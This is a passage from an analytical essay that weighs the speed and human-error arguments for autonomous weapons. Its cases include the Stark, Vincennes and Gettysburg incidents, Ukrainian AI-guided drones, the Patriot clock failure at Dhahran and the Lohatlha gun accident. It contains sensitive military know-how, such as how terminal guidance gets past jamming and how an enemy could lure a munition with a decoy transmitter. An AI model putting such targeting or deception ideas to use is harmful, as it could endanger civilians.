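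Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer Coontz. That crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship side-on, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the launcher for chaff, a cloud of material that confuses a missile's radar. The Stark's crew could have done the same. Eleven minutes passed between radar contact and the first hit, and four between the aircraft's turn toward the Stark and that hit, so the case is weak evidence that people are too slow and better evidence that they can fail to notice that a decision is due. A gun already on automatic would not have needed anyone to notice the missiles, but people would still have had to switch it on, maintain it and steer the ship so that it could fire.

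The Stark also had chaff, a fast defence that selects no target. The Naval Institute estimates that a full cloud of chaff would have formed within seconds and might have worked even if launched very late. If a crew is too slow to launch chaff, automating the launch endangers far fewer bystanders than automating a gun.

### Cut links in Ukraine

A drone pilot may have enough time to decide but be unable to send the command. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The link often fails shortly before impact, and an ordinary drone then misses or crashes.

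Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its flight to the target even if it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot marks the target on the video. Software on board then stores the target's image, looks for it in each new frame and corrects the drone's course, even if the target moves. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones could once recognise targets from 300 metres, but by early 2025 could do so from about a kilometre in combat and two in good conditions. The pilot still has to fly the drone within that range. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* notes that the mission may fail if the link drops before the automatic phase can begin.

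CSIS found that automatic navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. Crews could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a controlled comparison. The improvement also depends on the starting point. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of most FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent and that of new pilots as low as 10. A rate of 75 per cent would be 1.5 to 2.5 times that of most units, which is below the three to four times that CSIS gives.

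Part of the gain from guidance is lower cost, because fewer drones are needed for each hit. If each hand-flown drone has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, eight of them have a 73 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit, about the same as one guided drone. This assumes that the drones fail independently, but a jammer that defeats one will probably defeat the other seven. Where there is jamming, guidance makes possible a strike that extra hand-flown drones could not. A pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that without guidance his unit "simply could not hit" what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

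Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how the technology spread from short-range quadcopters in 2025 to drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front in 2026. One of these, the Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometres and is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used that number in three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The figure does not show how many drones hit their targets. Ukrainian suppliers include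 F-Drones, which makes the LITAVR drone, and The Fourth Law, which sells a guidance module that crews can fit to different models, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

### Did a person choose the target?

In most accounts, a person chose the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that all systems now in combat largely keep a person in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike in which a commander saw a vehicle on a reconnaissance drone's video and ordered the attack before the strike drone took off. The link was poor, but the software stayed locked on the target and carried out the order.

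The pilot does lose the chance to change their mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the link is down and a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, the pilot can't call off the attack and may not even see the car. A drone that hands control to the software only when the link fails carries less of this risk than one that does so on every flight.

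Other uses leave more to the software. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to sites near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to the Ukrainian account relayed by UNIAN, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but it is less clear whether they had chosen each aircraft.

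A drone can also fly to an area and search for a target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays the defence ministry's description of drones that navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images and then identify military equipment in live video. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that an operator may guide a drone only to the target's area, and it then searches by itself. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Unless a person has already chosen the specific target, such a drone is autonomous in the same way as the Harpy.

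Software for such searches has improved. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart without human help. By September 2026, Janes described the Hornet's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Yet according to Zhluktenko, the Hornet's operator marks the target and the target lock does the rest. Counts of AI-guided strikes therefore don't show how often a person chose the target.

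Jamming is a good reason to let a drone complete an attack that someone has already ordered on a particular target. It is a weaker reason to let the drone select a target, because the drone could instead abort the attack and crash in an empty field. The military would lose a drone and an opportunity, whereas a ship that doesn't fire in its own defence may sink. That opportunity can still matter a great deal. CSIS reports that Ukrainian officials see replacing soldiers with machines as a matter of survival against a larger army, and a supply truck that gets through may keep a Russian gun firing. But a commander who accepts the risk of hitting a wrong target for these reasons is relying on the attack's military value, which needs to be weighed against the harm a mistake would do.

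### Few tasks are that fast

Most of the examples that require a decision within seconds involve defence against missiles, rockets and drones. The defender cannot control when these arrive, and destroying them kills nobody on board. An attacker usually chooses when to strike and can wait for a better view or a working communications link. Some targets allow less time, such as a missile launcher that drives away soon after firing, but attacking a building, a bridge or a parked radar seldom requires a decision within seconds.

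Even in air defence, the argument from speed may apply to some targets but not others. Hawley accepts that intercepting ballistic missiles is too complex and quick for a person to take part in every step. But like the Defense Science Board, he doubts that Patriot's automatic mode suits skies full of ordinary aircraft, because the army took its logic from Safeguard, a system for the opening minutes of a nuclear war.

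### Authorisation in advance

When no one can approve each shot in time, a commander can still decide beforehand, with time to think, when the weapon may fire by itself. On a ship, the commander could switch the gun to automatic for ten minutes, limit it to one sector and to objects above a certain speed, and switch it off when the threat has passed. The Naval Institute thinks the Stark's officer should have put the Phalanx on automatic when the Mirage turned towards the ship, about four minutes before the first hit.

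Authorising automatic fire only for short periods also reduces the danger to friendly aircraft. If they pass at an even rate and the gun is on automatic for ten minutes a day instead of 24 hours, only 1/144 as many pass while it can fire without approval. The true reduction is probably smaller, because threats and friendly aircraft tend to be most numerous at the same times.

This solution depends on warning. If a missile comes over the horizon at 1,000 metres a second from an unseen launcher, the gun must already be on. A captain might therefore leave it on for the whole passage through a dangerous strait and keep friendly aircraft out of its range. Someone also has to recognise when to switch it on, and the Stark's officer did not do so in time.

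The permitted time and area can be larger where the commander can predict what will enter the area. Very little except missiles and jets moves at 300 metres a second within a mile of a warship. A road behind the front carries ambulances, buses and farm lorries as well as military trucks, and the mix changes by the hour. Over a ten-minute authorisation, what a drone hunting vehicles along that road will encounter may therefore be much harder to predict than what a ship's gun will.

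### When the enemy's speed becomes a reason for everything

Horowitz told Schneider that autonomy over the last kilometre becomes "an absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming. His claim is limited to one task and one obstacle, and the Ukrainian evidence mostly supports it. Others apply the same reasoning to war as a whole. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quotes Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warning that autonomous weapons will make the battlefield "totally ruthless", and says Ukraine has less than two years to master them first.

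He may be right about the race. But the premise that the enemy will act faster can be applied to any military task, including choosing targets, planning an offensive and answering a nuclear alert, so it can't show which of them a machine should perform. Both sides can also act on it, which leaves each with less time to decide. Anyone making the argument has to state how many seconds the task allows, how many a person needs, and what happens if nobody acts. The argument holds for defending a ship against a very fast missile. An officer with a day to approve a list of buildings can't claim to be too slow merely because the enemy's software produces its own list in a minute.

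## The argument from human error: when the person makes the mistake

A person with enough time to decide can still decide wrongly. Soldiers and sailors mistake friendly forces or passenger planes for enemies because they are frightened, tired, poorly trained or expecting an attack. Supporters of automation argue that a machine can do the same task with fewer errors, so removing the person would save lives.

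Hardly anyone disputes that people make such mistakes. It is harder to show that machines would make fewer, because that requires comparing a machine and a person who see the same objects and have the same information. Even if the machine does better, a military could use it to catch the person's mistakes and still leave the decision to the person.

### Arkin's robots without fear

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to unnecessarily damaging property or hitting a civilian. Arkin thinks robots could behave better than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly.

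Arkin's main reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait or move closer, and if the figure is armed and fires, the army loses a machine. Arkin adds that robots feel no anger, may carry better sensors, and are not prone to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information into a story one already believes.

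He also designed the ethical governor, software that checks a robot's decision to fire before the weapon can act on it. Programmers write the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement into the software as constraints. The governor blocks any shot that would break a prohibition or that the robot's orders don't call for.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that such rules are useless until the robot can tell who is a civilian. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and why, which even today's much better sensors may not reveal. Human Rights Watch objected in *Losing Humanity* that emotions also restrain people, since compassion makes some soldiers hold their fire and troops have refused to shoot at their own people. Nobody has measured whether compassion prevents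 more killing than fear and anger cause.

A drone pilot on another continent is in no danger and can wait before firing, just as a machine can. The self-preservation argument is therefore a reason to move people away from the weapon, but only a weak reason to take the decision from them. It also doesn't apply to warships, where an automatic gun that waits for certainty puts the sailors around it at risk.

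Arkin's proposal is narrower than many people who cite him suggest. He wants these robots to work alongside soldiers on specialised tasks, such as clearing buildings, and has supported a moratorium until they can meet his standard.

### USS Vincennes

Arkin illustrates scenario fulfilment with the case of the American cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the ship's crew fired two missiles at an aircraft they mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

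The Vincennes carried Aegis, a computer system that combines radar, tracking and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, could use its tapes to compare what the crew believed with the data Aegis had recorded.

| | What crew members reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing throughout |
| Radio reply | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | A civilian code |
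| Type of aircraft | F-14 | None |

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. Fogarty's team thought that an operator had queried the airliner but left his equipment set to the distance of the airfield, so it picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. After he reported an F-14, others in the combat centre called out falling altitudes while their consoles showed rising ones. The inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a major role. The captain, Will Rogers, had a little under four minutes to decide, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

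This case supports the argument better than any other. A computer using its own altitude data would not have concluded that the airliner was diving. But the equipment also made the mistake easier to make. The large displays showed no altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small screen and work out for themselves whether it was rising. According to Fisher and Kingma's *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001), the system also gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong plane's altitude.

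Altitude also doesn't identify an aircraft. Aegis had not identified the Airbus, and a program written to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from that airfield and ignored warnings might have fired too. But the captain of the nearby frigate Sides, which tracked the same aircraft, had correctly decided that it was no threat.

### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, made a similar mistake and shot down a friendly F/A-18F. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than the Vincennes and could combine its own data with data from other ships and aircraft.

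In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 to 22 December, hours after the group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Two Super Hornet jets were returning to the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the first for an anti-ship missile and fired at it. The jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The Gettysburg then fired at the second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

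The navy published its investigation in December 2025. It describes a crew that was short of reliable information:

- The IFF equipment had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, sometimes by showing out-of-date replies.
- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
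- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

Human error made all of this worse. A new shift had taken over in the combat centre while the jets were flying back, and nobody had told it about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Sailors believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, so they labelled the two jets "unknown". The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had played no part in planning that day's strikes. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

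Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had made the wrong decision given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their judgment that the decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group.

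An automatic weapon with the same faulty data would also have tracked unidentified objects flying towards the carrier, so this was not simply a human error. The IFF problem wasn't limited to the Gettysburg. A navy officer told TWZ that it existed "across the board", and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A rule that made ships fire automatically at unidentified tracks would have created the same danger on every ship with that fault.

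The crew had clues that didn't depend on the broken equipment. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. According to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*, investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on technology instead of their own judgment. The case counts against replacing judgment with technology, although it hardly shows that judgment is reliable.

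### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, allied fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Its statement, reported in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), called the event an "apparent" friendly fire incident. Kuwait accepted responsibility.

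The account of a pilot's error comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a port. The report relied on three people who knew the first findings, and Reuters could not confirm it independently, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft had been involved. The two versions are compatible, since "air defenses" can include fighters.

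Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three US F-15Es as losses to friendly fire, but that by 24 September, more than six months after the losses, published information had not fully explained why the jets were mistaken for enemy aircraft.

If the Journal's sources are right, one pilot made the same mistake three times before anyone could correct it. That weakens the assumption that a human operator will notice the first bad shot and stop. But the sources also said that the Kuwaitis had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, so the pilot may have acted on someone else's mistake or a machine error. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much of the error was his until investigators publish their findings.

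### Automation that saves pilots

A machine clearly does better than people at keeping fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on something else. These crashes have caused about 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

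The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has been in service on the US Air Force's F-16s since 2014. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, normally at five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear. The pilot doesn't need to act, but can override the system.

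Thuloweit describes a trainee who fainted during a manoeuvre over the American Southwest. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover" and saw the ground coming up fast. The autopilot had already started to roll the aircraft upright.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated but must be later than July 2020, when a rescue brought the total to 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The US Navy now plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,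 EA-18s*.

Counting each event on the list as a rescue means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious and the jet is diving at the ground.

Landing a drone is another flying task that machines can do well, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand from a ground station, while the US Army's related Gray Eagle lands itself. Comparing the two fleets' accident records would not isolate the effect of the landing method, because the aircraft, crews and airfields also differ.

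Accidents per flight hour, the usual measure, can also be misleading. Suppose one landing in 5,000 ends in a crash. A fleet whose flights last 20 hours makes 5,000 landings in 100,000 flight hours and has one crash. A fleet whose flights last 5 hours makes 20,000 landings in the same number of flight hours and has four crashes, although its landings are just as safe. A fair test would compare accidents per landing for the same type of drone, landed both ways in similar weather.

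### From avoiding the ground to choosing a target

Auto GCAS succeeds at avoiding the ground, a single goal that everyone shares. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and nobody tries to disguise it. But an enemy has every reason to learn how a targeting program identifies targets, and may then try to fool it by flying along an airliner's usual route or moving weapons in civilian lorries.

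The consequences of error differ just as much. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually spoils a manoeuvre, whereas if the system fails to pull up when it should, the pilot probably dies. Its designers can therefore accept some false alarms, which they keep rare by making the system wait until the last instant to act. A weapon's false alarm can kill a planeload of people. Engineers can also check afterwards whether a pull-up was necessary, but after a strike on a building or a convoy, the attacker may never learn who was inside, and so may not know that the software made a mistake and needs correcting.

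Some of these difficulties arise even without an enemy. The same engineers built a version of the system that also prevents collisions between aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, and the Air Force has lost an average of one F-16 a year to them. Wetsig reports that the software did well in flight tests in 2017, but that the Air Force could not put it into service because there was no suitable encrypted data link for sharing positions between aircraft. Although all of those pilots want to avoid a collision, the computer couldn't protect them reliably without information from the other aircraft. Choosing a target means classifying objects when an enemy may withhold information or deliberately falsify it.

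The Air Force also kept the pilot. Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds to prevent one kind of accident, then returns it to the pilot. It is therefore weak evidence for weapons that choose their own targets, because it has little in common with them beyond being automatic.

### The missing denominators

Lists of human errors in war are long, partly because people have made most of the decisions. Comparing people with machines requires dividing the number of errors each has made by the number of decisions.

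Suppose that people decide whether to fire 99,000 times and make 99 wrongful attacks, while machines decide 1,000 times and make 2. People are then responsible for 98 per cent of the wrongful attacks, even though the machines' rate is twice as high (one wrongful attack in every 500 decisions, compared with one in every 1,000 for people).

Real figures of this kind are missing on both sides. For the Gettysburg, the useful denominator would be the number of times American warships tracked a friendly aircraft during the Red Sea fighting and decided whether to fire. More than 30 ships took part, and Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the navy more than 200 times since October 2023. Neither number measures how often a crew correctly held fire on a friendly jet.

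The way militaries record events also affects the comparison. Auto GCAS leaves a record whenever it rescues a pilot, but a sailor who looks at an unidentified track, thinks it is probably an airliner and does nothing leaves almost no trace. If the Vincennes had not shot down Flight 655, outsiders would not know that the captain of the Sides had judged it correctly. When an operator acts on a machine's false data, investigators may record a human error. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the navy held the captain responsible and also repaired the software. An accurate count would need a separate category for errors that people and machines make together. That category would probably also include the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

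An absence of known machine errors proves little unless the machine has made a very large number of decisions. If its true error rate is r, the chance that it makes no error in n independent decisions is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. To be reasonably confident that a weapon attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, testers would therefore need to see it assess about 30,000 in a row without a mistake. The objects would also have to resemble those the weapon will meet in war, so 30,000 versions of the same ten airliners would not be enough.

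Militaries could collect better evidence without letting the software fire. A ship could run a targeting program in the background, record every track the program would have fired at, and compare that list with what the crew did and what the objects turned out to be. Militaries could also run the program on recordings of old engagements, including the tapes from the Vincennes. The comparison would be weakest for ground targets, because often no one can find out what they were, whereas many aircraft are eventually identified.

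### Correcting the person instead of removing them

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes about the question as someone who gave a mistaken order. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and another nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet.

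Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still considers it a mistake to let a machine decide. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He says a computer compares pixels with learned patterns and produces probabilities, and that more data won't turn this into judgment.

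His own story only partly supports that conclusion, because it shows human judgment failing. He doesn't show that a person would do better than a machine with the same information. But every input he had pointed the same way, so without a source that disagreed, a machine would probably have fired as well.

Ramos is also more confident about the sky than the evidence allows. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he says sensors can easily tell objects apart. But the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, as well as the Kuwaiti forces, all misidentified aircraft. The sky contains fewer objects than a street, but a returning jet and an incoming missile can look alike on a display when the IFF has failed.

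His remark about contradictions suggests a more modest use of the machine, in which a person still has to order the shot and software can warn against it. On the Vincennes, such a check could have warned that the supposed attacker was climbing. On the Gettysburg, it could have flagged that the IFF was unreliable and that the "missile" was flying where the carrier's jets come in to land. Arkin's governor already works partly this way, since it can block a shot but not order one. A computer can run the check in a fraction of a second, so it adds almost none of the delay that makes human approval so dangerous in a missile attack.

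Like a human veto, this check works best when the person and the software use different information. If each would wrongly attack 1 harmless object in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly attack only 1 in a million. If both rely on the same broken IFF, the rate may stay close to 1 in 1,000. A crew under attack would need a way to override the software. Crews might get used to overriding it, or stop checking targets themselves because they expect it to block mistaken attacks.

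## How automated weapons fail and how they can be stopped

Both the software that checks a crew's decisions and the weapon the crew supervises can fail. The causes vary, so a safeguard against one kind of failure may not prevent another. At Dhahran in 1991, a clock error built up over four days while the crew worked as normal. At a South African training ground in 2007, a gun killed nine soldiers within a second or two.

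### Software error: the clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Another 97 people were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base didn't fire. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

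When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would appear next. It then processes only the radar signals from that region, called the range gate. The computer treats the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate, but loses track of the missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

The prediction depends on the time since someone switched the system on. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer then converted the count into seconds. This amounts to multiplying by 0.1, which has endlessly many digits in binary, just as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. The errors that the auditors list fit a value cut off after 23 binary places:

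838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

Each tenth of a second was therefore about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error after one hour was about 0.0034 seconds. The gate was misplaced by a distance equal to the error multiplied by the missile's speed.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
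| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, enough for a Scud to fall outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its width. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but the auditors' text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed the shift would be about 575 metres, still far more than enough to put the Scud outside the gate.

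On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but army officials didn't work this out because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

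A human veto would not have saved anyone, because the computer never proposed a shot. The crew had the time and means to correct the fault but didn't know about it.

### Mechanical failure: the gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament (Lekota, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

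The first reports suggested that a computer was at fault. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed a newspaper account of an officer who risked her life trying to stop a "computerised" gun as it fired hundreds of shells. ITWeb reported that the army was looking into a possible software glitch. Lekota, however, described a shorter burst and said the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. Computerised limits on the gun's movement applied only in electric mode.

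In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. A connection between the lever that selects the hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, as Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). The army and the police ruled out both human negligence and software as causes, according to Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008).

Accounts differ on how many shots the gun fired and how quickly. In his published statement, Lekota said it fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said an eighth of a second. Fifteen shots in an eighth of a second would mean 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, far too fast for a gun of this calibre. Engelbrecht says it fired eight shells in two seconds.

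Before the inquiry reported, an expert from Jane's offered another theory, that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret. He called the incident "a very tragic accident, but it is not a robot gone out of control" (Engadget, *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, 2007).

The sharpest disagreement is about negligence. Richard Young, who runs a defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops that keep the gun from turning beyond a set arc appeared to have been missing. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, asked why fixed safety pins had not held the gun within its firing area. He also demanded that the government publish the full report, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

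If the official account is right, no software was choosing targets, so the accident isn't evidence against letting software choose them. It does show that some failures happen too fast for a person to stop, since nobody can run to a gun and disable it in two seconds. If someone had fitted an end-stop that morning, it would have worked without anyone having to notice the fault.

### Unfamiliar conditions: a missile that wasn't there

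An automated system can work exactly as designed and still fail in a situation its designers did not foresee. Engineers call this brittleness. It contributed to the Patriot's failure at Dhahran, because the designers had expected the system to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Scharre attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, which may have arisen because units had set up their radars in a non-standard arrangement. After an earlier shootdown, units were keeping their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic fire. The operator, who believed a missile was coming, brought the system to "ready". But the battery was also in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. As of 2016, army investigators still didn't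 know why the interceptor had homed in on the jet.

The operator had either forgotten the automatic setting or never known about it. Scharre counts this as a case with a human in the loop, but the operator didn't approve a shot in any useful sense. The army's precaution after the first accident also depended on every operator remembering what "ready" would do in each mode.

### Enemy deception

A weapon's operators, unlike those of a power station or an airliner, have an enemy who is studying their equipment. The enemy can break into the weapon's software, send it false data, or exploit its predictable reactions. Scharre calls the last of these behavioural hacking.

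His example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. US regulators at first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and the way high-frequency trading programs reacted. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market. One regulator called him "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Researchers still dispute how much each cause mattered.

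Chaff exploits an anti-ship missile's predictable reactions in much the same way, since the missile homes in on whatever looks like a ship to its radar. An enemy could also use a weapon's reactions to direct it at chosen victims. For example, if a loitering munition attacks any transmitter that resembles a certain radar, someone could switch on such a transmitter beside a hospital.

Stock exchanges responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, these breakers halted trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war this way, so each military has to build its own circuit breakers.

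### Weapons that learn from examples

It is harder to predict which conditions will be unfamiliar to a weapon that uses machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images instead of writing rules for recognising a tank, and they may not know which features it relies on. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. Engineers have improved such networks a great deal since then, but the experiment showed that a network can be very confident in a mistake that no person would make. Knowing how colleagues make mistakes may therefore not help an operator predict when the software will fail.

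More recent evidence from the war in Ukraine is mostly about changed conditions rather than deception. According to CSIS figures for early 2025, the drones could recognize targets from only half as far away in combat as in good conditions. At half the distance, a vehicle fills four times as much of the same camera's picture, so the software needed roughly four times as much detail in combat.

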